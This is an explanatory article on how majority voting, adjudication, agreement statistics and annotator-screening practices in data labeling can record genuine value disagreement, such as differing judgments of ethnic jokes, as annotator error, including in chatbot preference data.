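# How majority voting and adjudication turn value disagreement into apparent annotator error

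## What happens when annotators give the same item different labels?

Data annotation means labeling texts, images or other items so that a computer program can learn from them. For example, a company that wants software to detect hateful posts pays people, called annotators, to read thousands of posts and mark each one "hateful" or "acceptable". It then trains a model to apply the same labels to new posts. Some annotators are specialists, such as doctors or linguists, and many are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through an online platform. Chatbot developers also pay annotators to compare two answers and choose the better one.

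Annotators often give the same item different labels, but most training methods need one label per item, called the gold label. The model learns to reproduce this label, and developers later measure its accuracy against it. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, counts reliance on a single label among the crucial assumptions of present-day learning systems. Someone therefore has to combine the labels into one or keep them separate, and that choice determines whether a model can learn that annotators disagreed.

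### From several labels to one

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes four stages in the usual project. Developers collect the items, choose the permitted labels, have people apply them, and combine the results so that each item has one label. Annotators also receive guidelines, which are written rules on when each label applies. Guidelines for hateful posts might state whether jokes count or whether the writer's intention matters. Crowdsourcing guidelines often fit on the screen beside the item, while expert projects can have many pages of guidelines, which the project leaders revise several times during a pilot.

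Projects collect more than one label per item mainly to catch bad labels from annotators who misread a post, get tired, or click at random to earn the fee faster. Comparing labels also shows whether different people can apply the guidelines consistently. But every extra label costs money that could have paid for labeling a new item. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reported that in standard practice, more than 90 percent of items were often labeled by only one annotator each, and a small shared portion was used to measure agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement*, a paper from October 2026, still describes this division of labor as a way to save time and money. Disagreement can't be detected on items that only one person labels.

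Suppose a project pays five annotators to label the same joke about an ethnic group. All five understand the joke, but three mark it "acceptable" and two mark it "hateful". The project's method for handling the disagreement determines what the dataset records.

| Method | What the dataset holds for the joke |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | acceptable |
| Adjudication | acceptable or hateful, according to the ruling |
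| Soft label | acceptable 0.6, hateful 0.4 |
| Separate storage | annotator 1: acceptable; 2: acceptable; 3: acceptable; 4: hateful; 5: hateful |

A majority vote needs no further human work because a program can count the labels. Some projects require more than a bare majority. If a project allowed only one dissenter, the joke would get no label, and the project would either discard it or ask someone else to decide.

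Adjudication settles the label through a further ruling by an expert or senior annotator, or through discussion, usually under the guidelines. If those guidelines count any joke that demeans people for their ethnicity as hateful, the adjudicator will record "hateful" even if three of five annotators voted otherwise. Whether the label comes from a majority vote or adjudication, the dataset keeps only that label, and later users cannot tell from it that annotators disagreed.

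The soft label keeps the share of annotators who chose each label, so a model can learn how divided they were, but not who chose which label. Storing each annotator's label separately keeps that information too. Researchers call such records disaggregated labels. Anyone who has them can compute the majority label or the 0.6 and 0.4 shares later, but can't recover the five votes from "acceptable" alone. This is a good part of why Plank urges projects to release each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data.

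In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those that might have needed to combine several labels into one, 34% reported majority voting and 14% reported that skilled annotators settled items by hand. Another 46% did not report their method clearly or at all, so an outsider cannot tell whether their gold labels came from a vote or adjudication. The sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so ordinary practice is probably less well documented.

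### What agreement statistics measure

Careful researchers measure how often annotators agree before combining their labels. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. However, annotators can agree by chance. Two people who choose at random between two labels will match on about half the items, and far more often if both use one label nearly all the time.

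Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), work through a small case. Two annotators sort 100 utterances from conversations into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 of them and both choose "request" for 50, so percent agreement is 0.7. But one annotator uses "statement" for 30% of the utterances and the other for 40%. Had they handed out their labels blindly in those proportions, both would have said "statement" in 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of cases and "request" in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which makes 0.54 by luck alone. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond luck and divides it by the most that was possible:

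κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, 70% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about a third.

Cohen's kappa covers two annotators. With more than two, researchers usually compare them in pairs. The five people who judged the joke form ten pairs. Three of those pairs match on "acceptable" and one on "hateful", so agreement on this item is 4 out of 10.

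Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so again 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Alpha works for any number of annotators, for ordered scales as well as plain categories, and for datasets in which some annotators labeled only some of the items, which makes it convenient for crowdsourced work. In an example from Krippendorff's (2011) *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six. Alpha is only 0.095 because fourteen of the twenty labels are zeros, so chance alone would produce matches on about 56% of the items.

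Rare labels make this effect much stronger. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four studies in which annotators gave matching labels more than 85% of the time while alpha stayed below 0.45, because fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The same arithmetic applies to any collection with few hateful posts, where a low alpha can come from a handful of contested items among thousands of easy ones.

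Krippendorff advised treating labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. Klie and colleagues call such conventional cut-offs arbitrary, and most of the alpha values they found in published datasets were below 0.667. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to agreement measures, likewise advises interpreting agreement in the context of the task and not as an absolute grade for the data.

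All of these figures count mismatches regardless of their cause, and changing the cut-off doesn't fix that. If one annotator misses a slur in the joke and another sees it, the mismatch is the same size as when both see it but disagree about what is acceptable. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, since, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

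Guidelines can also create artificial agreement. Aroyo and Welty cite a project whose annotators had to mark where people were located. One sentence read that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". The guidelines required annotators to record her as being in the capital, though a natural reading is that she was somewhere else. Annotators who follow such a rule will agree with one another, but their agreement is little evidence of what the sentence means.

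### Noise or information

On the older view, each item has one true label, which annotators identify imperfectly. Artstein and Poesio write that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labeling scheme does not suit the data. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes common explanations for the inconsistency, such as a confusing task or inexperienced, uninformed or biased annotators. The remedies on this view are better training, tighter guidelines and a vote.

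The view also has a mathematical form. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces it to a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The model assumes a single hidden label for each item and a set of error rates for each annotator. It estimates both together and gives more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. This improves on a plain vote when some annotators are careless. For the joke, however, the model assumes that either the two annotators who said "hateful" made an error or the other three did. A project that scores its annotators against the gold label will then record the votes that differ from it as mistakes.

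For many tasks, assuming that each item has one true label does little harm. Plank accepts this assumption for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but rejects it for whether a comment is toxic. However, Fleisig and colleagues cite an image-labeling study in which people disagreed even about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

Perspectivism is the view that datasets and models should keep differing judgments because the differences carry information. Aroyo and Welty gave an early and forceful statement of it in 2015, writing that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Their evidence came from medical sentences. When asked how certain contrast agents related to a disease seen in patients with kidney failure, some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and either reading was reasonable. Another sentence said that with antibiotics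 in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Annotators split on whether it stated that antibiotics treat typhus, but they all agreed when a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment. The amount of disagreement was a usable measure of how clear each sentence was.

In *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (2020), Basile called for a move away from gold standards built by majority vote, with irony and abusive language as the main cases. Basile and co-authors (2021) argued that combining labels also causes problems in tasks that are not highly subjective. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) published the proposal under the name perspectivism and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. A weak perspectivist collects many judgments but may still reduce them to one label, while a strong perspectivist keeps them all through training or testing.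 The project with the joke could therefore be weakly perspectivist and still store only the label "acceptable". Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) use the same two terms in their survey of the field, *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*.

Cabitza and colleagues support the wider claim with a radiology study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases, so the majority label misrepresented each of them at least some of the time. The study is good evidence that experts disagree too, but weaker evidence that the dissenting diagnoses should have been kept, because a patient either has the condition or does not, and some of those diagnoses were presumably wrong.

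In 2022, Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in labeling, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an uncertain annotator, a real difference of opinion or several answers being correct. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing answers cannot all be correct.

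Human label variation includes disagreements about meaning as well as about values. The annotators who split over typhus disagreed about what a sentence stated, and their values weren't involved. The five who read the joke agreed about what it said but disagreed about whether it was acceptable to say. More context or a clearer sentence could resolve the disagreement over typhus, but not the one over the joke.

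Perspectivists do not claim that every odd label is a viewpoint. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that spam and inattention are common, and they regard removing them without also removing minority opinions as one of the main practical difficulties of the approach. The older habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise also persists. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) criticized it in their review of research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues.

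### The same split in chatbot training

Chatbot developers face a slightly different form of the problem because their annotators mostly compare answers instead of labeling items one by one. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If a user asks for a joke about an ethnic group and five annotators compare a reply that tells one with a reply that declines, they may well split three to two again. The two minority votes can affect the reward model only if the developers kept them.

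## How does a difference in values come to be recorded as an error?

When the project in the earlier example keeps "acceptable" for the joke, the two people who chose "hateful" have been outvoted but not yet marked wrong. That happens when the project scores each person's labels against the gold label and then decides who may continue. These steps make sense if the losing labels came from carelessness, but a project can take them without anyone finding out why the two people chose "hateful".

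### From a lost vote to an error score

Annotators are often outvoted. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a test of how well language models infer what online shoppers want, treats the majority answer of three annotators as the correct one for each question. Across its four tasks, one annotator disagreed with the other two on 24,535 of 56,000 questions, or about 44%.

Such labels turn into apparent errors once someone compares each annotator's work with the gold labels, which Klie and colleagues list among the usual ways to judge annotators. A project can measure how far each person deviates from the majority, or it can include control questions that experts have already answered. Adjudication produces apparent errors too. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) propose their own test for telling mistakes from legitimate variation. They also describe the conventional procedure,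 in which annotators discuss their reasons and converge on one label, and any label that someone changed along the way counts as an annotation error. The record is therefore the same whether an annotator gave in to end the discussion or noticed a misread word.

According to Klie and colleagues, projects use the scores to decide whether to retrain annotators, send their batches back or remove them from the team. High scorers may get bonuses or more demanding work, such as adjudication. Where the majority sets the standard, the people who settle later disputes will therefore tend to be those who agreed with it. Of the publications in their survey that used human annotators, 18% reported a qualification test, 13% reported removing annotators and 9% reported discarding items because of low agreement. The true shares may be higher, since 45% mentioned no method of improving quality.

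*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) documents most of the sequence in one project, a dataset of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising labeled for sentiment. All 14 annotators reached the required Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65 in a qualification round. During the main work, 2% of the items were control questions. Anyone whose agreement fell below the threshold had to stop, retrain on the relevant ambiguous cases and qualify again, while the team reviewed the affected batches and relabeled them where necessary. Some disagreement about such comments could well be political, and retraining would correct annotators who disagreed for political reasons as readily as those who had read carelessly. The team logged both original labels for every comment that went to adjudication, so other researchers can still study those disputes.

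Other projects screen more people out at the start. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI tutors undermine learning, for instance by giving answers away. Annotators could begin the main task only after matching at least 80% of the gold labels in a practice round, and 24 of the 33 crowdworkers who took this qualification test passed. Agreement was highest, at a kappa of 0.82, when undergraduates checked whether questions were scientifically sound and realistic. It fell to 0.74 when doctoral students judged whether an exchange posed a particular risk to learning, and to 0.69 when crowdworkers made the same judgment. The researchers expected this decline because judgments about teaching are more subjective. But all three figures describe people who had already matched an answer key. The nine crowdworkers who failed may have misunderstood the definitions or may have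 had other ideas about good teaching, and a failing score is consistent with either.

Training and discussion also raise agreement among the annotators who stay. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more intensive training went with higher agreement. Basile notes that some projects calculate agreement before and after "harmonization", in which annotators discuss disputed items or go back to the guidelines, to show how well it worked. Agreement will nearly always be higher afterward, because harmonization is meant to remove disagreement. It rises as much when annotators set their own standards aside as when they correct slips.

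A project can also remove items instead of annotators. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, collected Chinese social media posts and recorded whether each writer supported or opposed the people and events mentioned. If annotators disagreed, a panel of three that included a senior reviewer settled the label by vote or discussion, and the project excluded posts with "irreconcilable ambiguity". In all, data cleaning removed 36,379 of 107,310 posts, about a third. The grounds given were contradictions, ambiguity and unclear targets, none of which is openly a dispute about values. The stated purpose of the procedure was to keep difficult cases from "artificially lowering" agreement. The reported kappa of 0.82 covers all 107,310 posts, so the exclusions may not have inflated it. But researchers who regard low agreement on hard cases as artificial have little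 reason to ask what the disagreement was about.

### Screening for the first chatbots

Chatbot developers adopted these habits early, although they knew the habits were poorly suited to their data. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that its comparisons lacked "unambiguous ground truth" and that low agreement made it harder for the contractor supplying the annotators to control quality.

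OpenAI chose the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers labeled a set of prompts and answers, some of them "sensitive", meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings (toxic, sexual or political content, for example), and measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels. They also compared the candidates' rankings of chatbot answers with their own. The cutoff was about 75% on both tests, but the researchers applied it flexibly. They also considered a writing exercise and, to assemble a team with a wide range, asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize.

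Judgments about what is sensitive, and which of two answers is better, depend partly on values, so a candidate could miss the 75% cutoff without misreading anything. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time. At that rate, a typical researcher would have narrowly missed the cutoff, though this is only a loose comparison because the two projects used different material.

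It's less clear that the screening made the InstructGPT team more uniform. The selected annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while a group that OpenAI hired without the screening test reached 77.3%. In the summarization project, leaving out annotators with lower agreement did not help either. Still, the approach became common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of chatbot training from human feedback, describes two standard screens, one for agreement among annotators and another for agreement with experts, which is used to keep only the annotators who match the experts closely.

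### Why voting works when there is one right answer

Majority voting has a good mathematical justification. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind. Suppose a question has one correct answer, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently. Then a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

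Take five annotators who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is correct if three, four or all five of them are right:

P(majority correct) = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

The majority vote of five fairly good annotators is thus very accurate. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 32% of the time. Klie and colleagues similarly state that voting in annotation treats all annotators as equally reliable and their errors as random.

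In practice, voting helps, but less than the theorem predicts. In OpenAI's summarization project, single annotators matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label of three annotators matched them 77% of the time. If the researchers' labels had been correct and the annotators' errors independent, agreement with three votes should have been about 81%. Some comparisons may have been hard for everyone, or the researchers' own labels may have been open to dispute. Either would explain the shortfall, and the figures don't show which is the reason.

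Now suppose that nobody makes a mistake. Everyone in some population understands a certain comment, but 70% find it acceptable and 30% find it hateful. If a project draws five annotators at random, the same formula, with 0.7 in place of 0.8, gives a majority for "acceptable" 84% of the time. With 25 annotators the figure is 98%, and with a very large panel it is practically 100%. Adding annotators makes the gold label look more secure, even though opinion is still divided 70 to 30.

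The calculation also shows how much an annotator's error score can depend on who else is on the panel. Two separate panels of five would give such a comment opposite gold labels about 27% of the time. In those cases, an annotator who finds the comment hateful would be marked right on one panel and wrong on the other, even though the comment and the annotator's reasons are the same.

A large panel will still show what most people in that population accept, and 70% is a real majority. But the theorem gives no reason to treat the other 30% as mistaken, because it assumes that a correct answer exists, and a lopsided vote isn't evidence that one does.

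### Ten annotators and one cutoff

Suppose a project scores its annotators as well as its items. Ten people label the same 100 comments as hateful or acceptable. They all agree on 80. The other 20 are jokes about ethnic groups, which seven annotators label acceptable and three label hateful. The three are consistently applying a stricter standard, not being careless.

The majority decides, so all 20 jokes receive the gold label "acceptable". The seven annotators in the majority then score 100% against the gold labels, and the three in the minority score 80%. If the project requires 85%, all three must leave.

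Removing the three strict annotators raises the project's average pairwise agreement from about 91% to 100%. Ten annotators form 45 pairs. In 21 of them, a strict annotator is paired with one of the other seven, and they agree on 80 of the 100 comments. The other 24 pairs agree on all 100, so the average before the removal is (21 × 80 + 24 × 100) / 45, or about 91%.

| | All ten annotators | After the 85% cutoff |
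|---|---|---|
| Lowest score against the gold labels | 80% | 100% |
| Average pairwise agreement | 91% | 100% |
| "Hateful" votes on the 20 jokes | 30% | 0% |
| Jokes with the gold label "acceptable" | 20 | 20 |

The gold labels are the same before and after, so a model trained on them learns nothing new. But the project can now report perfect agreement, which readers will take as a sign of careful work. If it recruits replacements and uses these 100 comments as an entrance test, strict candidates will fail and lenient ones will pass. Hardly any labels in later batches will then reflect the stricter view, even if the project keeps every individual label.

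Real annotation is messier than this, and real cutoffs also remove people who should be removed. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for finding spammers, meaning annotators who answer without doing the task. Most of these methods look for unusual patterns of labeling. Under most of the methods tested, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions in the data without making the filter any better at catching spam. Most spammers produced labels that were statistically similar to those of good annotators, while some conscientious people with minority opinions stood out. The filters worked best when they removed very few people.

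The spammers whom such methods could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern. *SessionIntentBench* screened for a similar pattern and excluded workers who heavily favored one option regardless of the question. The five workers it lists as examples each chose one option for 65% to 72% of their answers. The paper interprets this as low engagement, which is plausible for questions about shopping. In a hate speech project, though, an annotator with a very lenient or very strict standard could answer honestly and produce the same figures.

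### What the Dawid-Skene model adds

Unlike a plain vote, the Dawid-Skene model gives more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene were trying to recover patients' true responses from inconsistent records. Their method is now widely used in crowdsourcing.

The model describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each possible true label. If 20 of the 80 undisputed comments in the example above are hateful and 60 are acceptable, then one of the three strict annotators would have this matrix:

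| True label | Annotator says "hateful" | Annotator says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| hateful | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| acceptable | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The 0.25 arises because the project counts 80 comments as acceptable, including the 20 jokes, and this annotator called 20 of those 80 hateful.

Nobody knows the true labels or the matrices in advance, so the model estimates both in turn through a procedure called expectation-maximization. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset, sets out the steps:

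1. Guess the most likely label for each item from the annotators' labels.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely labels again, now taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

For step 3, the model multiplies how common a label is overall by the probability that each annotator would have answered as he or she did if that label were true. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

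P(true label = k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × … × θₘ(k)

Here π(k) is the overall share of items with label k, and each θ is the matching entry from one annotator's confusion matrix.

A model that weights annotators by their estimated accuracy works very well when some of them are careless. Suppose that two careful people, each right 95% of the time, call a comment hateful, and three careless people, each right 55% of the time, call it acceptable. A majority vote returns "acceptable". If the two labels are equally common overall, the careful pair's answers favor "hateful" by (0.95/0.05)² = 361 to 1, while the other three answers favor "acceptable" by (0.55/0.45)³, or about 1.8 to 1. The model therefore puts the probability of "hateful" above 99%. Someone who clicks at random has no influence, because their answers are equally likely whatever the truth is.

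The model has no outside evidence about who is reliable, so it estimates each annotator's error rates from how far they agree with their peers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes this as "a popularity contest for labels". In the ten-annotator example, the model starts from the majority's labels and calculates that the seven made no errors and that the three raised a false alarm on a quarter of the acceptable comments. Because these estimates imply that none of the seven would ever call a hateful comment acceptable, the model puts the probability that the jokes are acceptable at 100%. Further rounds don't change this result, so the model treats a seven-to-three split as certainty and records the minority's disagreement as an error rate.

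This result depends on an assumption that the strict annotators break. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the assumption that an annotator's answer depends on the item only through its true label and that, given that label, the annotators' errors are independent. If three annotators each independently raised false alarms on a quarter of 80 acceptable comments, all three should wrongly flag the same comment only about once (80 × 0.25³ = 1.25). In the example, all three wrongly flag the same 20 comments. Careless people rarely make such identical errors, so the pattern suggests a shared standard, which the model cannot represent. It can describe an annotator who overuses "hateful", but not one who is strict about ethnic jokes and relaxed about swearing.

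*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) compares crowdsourcing to a network of sensors that observe the same event and report to a center, which fits the model's assumptions. If three out of ten thermometers show a higher temperature, an engineer will suspect that those three are faulty, because there is only one temperature. But people who judge a joke may not be measuring the same thing, so those in the minority are not necessarily wrong.

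Some later models relax parts of this. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. A contested joke can then count as hard, which penalizes the annotators who lost the vote less, but the model still allows only one correct answer. *NUTMEG* (2025) goes further and allows different groups of annotators to have different true labels for the same item. In its simulations, the minority group supplied a quarter as much data as the majority. As the two groups differed on more items, other methods still recovered the majority's labels accurately but became less accurate on the minority's. They could also rate good annotators as poor, leading a practitioner to mistake systematic disagreement for low quality. *NUTMEG* recovered most labels for both groups, but it was less accurate for the minority,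 partly because some items had too few minority annotators to tell a real difference from spam.

These results come from simulations, in which the researchers decide what each group believes. Dawid-Skene also probably has little direct effect on published text datasets, since Klie and colleagues found that only about 1% of projects reported any probabilistic method of this kind. But projects that do use it don't always apply it to factual tasks. *DAiSEE* applied it to judgments of how bored, confused, frustrated or engaged people in short videos looked, and reported the resulting labels after removing "bad annotators".

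### When a ruling replaces the vote

The guidelines in the earlier example count jokes that demean people for their ethnicity as hateful, so an adjudicator will side with the three strict annotators, and the gold labels of all 20 jokes will change. An adjudicator who reads the annotators' reasons may also catch a mistake that most of them made.

But the other seven are now recorded as making the errors, and they score 80%. If they knew the rule and overlooked it, they made a mistake. If they had no such rule, or read an ambiguous one differently, they were marked wrong for disagreeing with whoever wrote the guidelines or made the ruling. A platform may have good reasons to enforce one rule for everybody. An annotator who departs from it has then failed to apply the rule, but that doesn't show that they misjudged the joke.

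OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT show how much the correct answer can depend on such choices. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI told annotators producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator who consistently preferred the more helpful of two answers, even when it was somewhat more harmful, would have followed the instructions while producing training data but often broken them in the final evaluations.

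It also matters who the adjudicators are. Basile observes that the "experts" in annotation projects are often just the researchers running the project, or their associates, students and friends. Discussion among such people can produce high agreement. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers who judged separately agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but those who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed on about 95%. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether they pointed out details that others had missed or talked one another into a common taste.

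*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Forum AI, describes a more deliberate system. The company recruits experts from across the political spectrum to assess how chatbots report the news, including whether an answer is politically neutral. When the experts disagree, a senior expert settles the label. If disagreement persists, the team revises the written standards, aiming for a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. Unusually, the procedure also has a category, "reasonable pluralism", for disputes in which nobody is confused and the experts differ "at a deep level". Those cases go to a larger group of experts, who work under the same guidelines. If they cannot agree either, they take a majority vote.

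Even when the project recognizes a disagreement as reasonable, the gold set has only one label. Forum AI then uses that set to calibrate and test an automated judge, and scores the judge as wrong whenever it agrees with the experts whose label was not chosen. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that the single label "collapses ambiguity" that may be meaningful, and they plan to mark contested cases as contested in future versions.

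## How can a mistake be told from a real difference?

Forum AI relies on its experts to recognize when a disagreement is reasonable. Most projects have only the labels. To tell a mistake from a real difference, they can ask the same person again, ask for reasons, or ask more people.

### What each cause predicts

A "hateful" label on the joke from the earlier examples could have at least five causes. The annotator may have misread a word or pressed the wrong button. The guidelines may not cover jokes, so the annotator has to guess. The text may have two readings, or its meaning may depend on a conversation that the annotator can't see. The annotator may understand the joke and the rules as everyone else does but have a different threshold for calling something hateful. Or the annotator may have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it.

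*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of research on labeling toxic comments, covers several of these causes. It notes that annotators often can't ask the project's leaders about an unclear instruction while they work. If a comment is shown without its context, they also have to imagine the context, and different people may imagine different ones.

The causes predict different results when a project looks further:

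| Cause | Same person, asked again | Asked for a reason | More annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually corrects the label | withdraws it or gives a reason that doesn't fit the text | the dissenting share falls to the rate of slips |
| Unclear instruction | repeats the label until someone clarifies the rule | cites a different reading of the rule | the split persists until the rule changes |
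| Ambiguous text | repeats the label if settled on one reading | describes a different meaning or situation | the split persists, though context may change it |
| Different threshold or value | repeats the label | agrees on the facts and draws the line elsewhere | the split persists |
| No settled opinion | may well change the label | gives a reason that shifts with the wording or the occasion | the split persists, but individuals change sides |

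Chen and Zhang (2023) describe a workflow called *Judgment Sieve* that scores each item separately for ambiguity and for disagreement. Ambiguous items get more context, while disputed items go to a discussion that also produces new guidelines. As with harmonization, though, a new guideline can make labels agree without showing why annotators disagreed, because those who think the rule is wrong may follow it too.

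### Asking the same annotator again

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had people judge whether YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects were sexist. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled all the comments in that dialect, and later sessions repeated some comments they had already labeled. Annotators gave the 96 repeated comments the same label as before 93.4% of the time on average. Yet the three annotators disagreed with each other on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments in the final dataset.

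It is possible to work out roughly how many splits carelessness alone would produce. Let each annotator slip with probability e, independently each time. Two labels from one person then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), and three labels from three people split with probability 3e(1 − e). Splits should therefore be one and a half times as common as reversals:

expected splits = 1.5 × 6.6% ≈ 10%

The actual figure was more than three times as high. The expected ratio would be the same if some comments were harder than others, or if all three annotators were equally undecided about a comment and answered at random, because people would then contradict themselves as often as they contradicted each other. These annotators disagreed with one another far more than with themselves, so neither slips nor shared indecision can explain most of the splits. The calculation assumes that the repeated comments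 were typical and that nobody remembered their first answer. Memory would make annotators look more consistent than they were, but their true rate of reversal would have to be over three times the observed rate to account for the splits.

An annotator who gives the same label twice may be making the same mistake twice. The guidelines in this project counted "benevolent" sexism, which presents a stereotype of women as a compliment or as protection. An annotator who overlooked that rule would give the same labels both times as one who rejected it. All nine annotators scored at least 95% on clear-cut control comments, so serious misunderstandings are unlikely. But in the Moroccan group, the share of comments each of the three annotators called sexist ranged from 33% to 55%. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that annotators had different thresholds, but note that clear cases don't test where people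 draw the line.

### Adding more annotators

Three labels on a comment aren't enough to tell a slip from real disagreement. A two-to-one vote looks the same in either case, and its likely cause depends on the mix of comments in the dataset. Suppose everyone finds one kind of comment acceptable, but each annotator slips 5% of the time. On a second kind, nobody slips, but 20% of people honestly find the comment hateful. By the formula above, three annotators will split over 14% of the first kind and 48% of the second. If the two kinds are equally common, about three-quarters of the splits come from real disagreement. If nine comments in ten are of the first kind, nearly three-quarters come from slips.

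With 50 annotators, the difference would usually be clear, because a comment of the first kind would get two or three "hateful" votes and a comment of the second kind about ten.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected labels at this scale for a task called natural language inference. Annotators read one sentence, assume it is true, and judge whether a second sentence is also true. The researchers took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowdworkers, who answered on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After filtering, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 labels each.

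If disagreement were only noise, the answers for a pair should form one cluster around the true answer, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones. A real difference in interpretation should produce two clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two statistical models to each pair's labels, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten labels they had held out. Most pairs needed only one curve. But about 20% had a substantial second cluster, and where the fitted model used more than one curve, it generally predicted the held-out labels better. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

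So disagreement often remains when more annotators are added, though most pairs had a consensus. The test is limited because the researchers did not ask the same people twice, so a second cluster might include people who would answer differently another day. A sentence that a third of its readers consistently misread would also produce two clusters. And before the analysis, the researchers removed 14 workers whose answers correlated poorly with other people's, which can exclude consistent dissenters along with careless workers.

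They also rescaled each worker's scores to the same average and spread, so that differences in how workers used the slider would not look like disagreement. That makes sense for questions about meaning, but in a hate speech project it would remove some of the difference between strict and lenient annotators, which may be what the researchers need to find.

Missing context could also explain disagreement, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this explanation. They asked people to compare single words, then sentences containing those words, then a full paragraph with a sentence. Disagreement grew as they added context. The average variance of the answers rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Most people agreed, for example, that "boating" alone neither implies nor rules out "picnicking". After a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided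 that the two were incompatible and a smaller group did not. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could add noise, and the researchers call the result preliminary. But tiredness should spread answers out rather than sort them into two clusters, and the evidence for separate clusters also grew between words and sentences. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* cites research in which extra background changed people's judgments of most comments, but context may change judgments without bringing people closer to agreement.

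Even with a large panel, it can be unclear why individuals chose their labels. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that the same split can arise because everyone is unsure or because people hold different firm readings. Asking the same people again could help distinguish these cases, since unsure people should sometimes change their answers. The paper also warns against taking agreement as proof that an item is clear. In one item, 82 of 100 annotators accepted that technological advancement meant advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other ways.

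### Asking for reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built their test, VariErr NLI, around annotators' explanations. It uses natural language inference, in which annotators label whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators, the paper's first author and three master's students in computational linguistics, labeled 500 items. They could choose several labels for an item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations.

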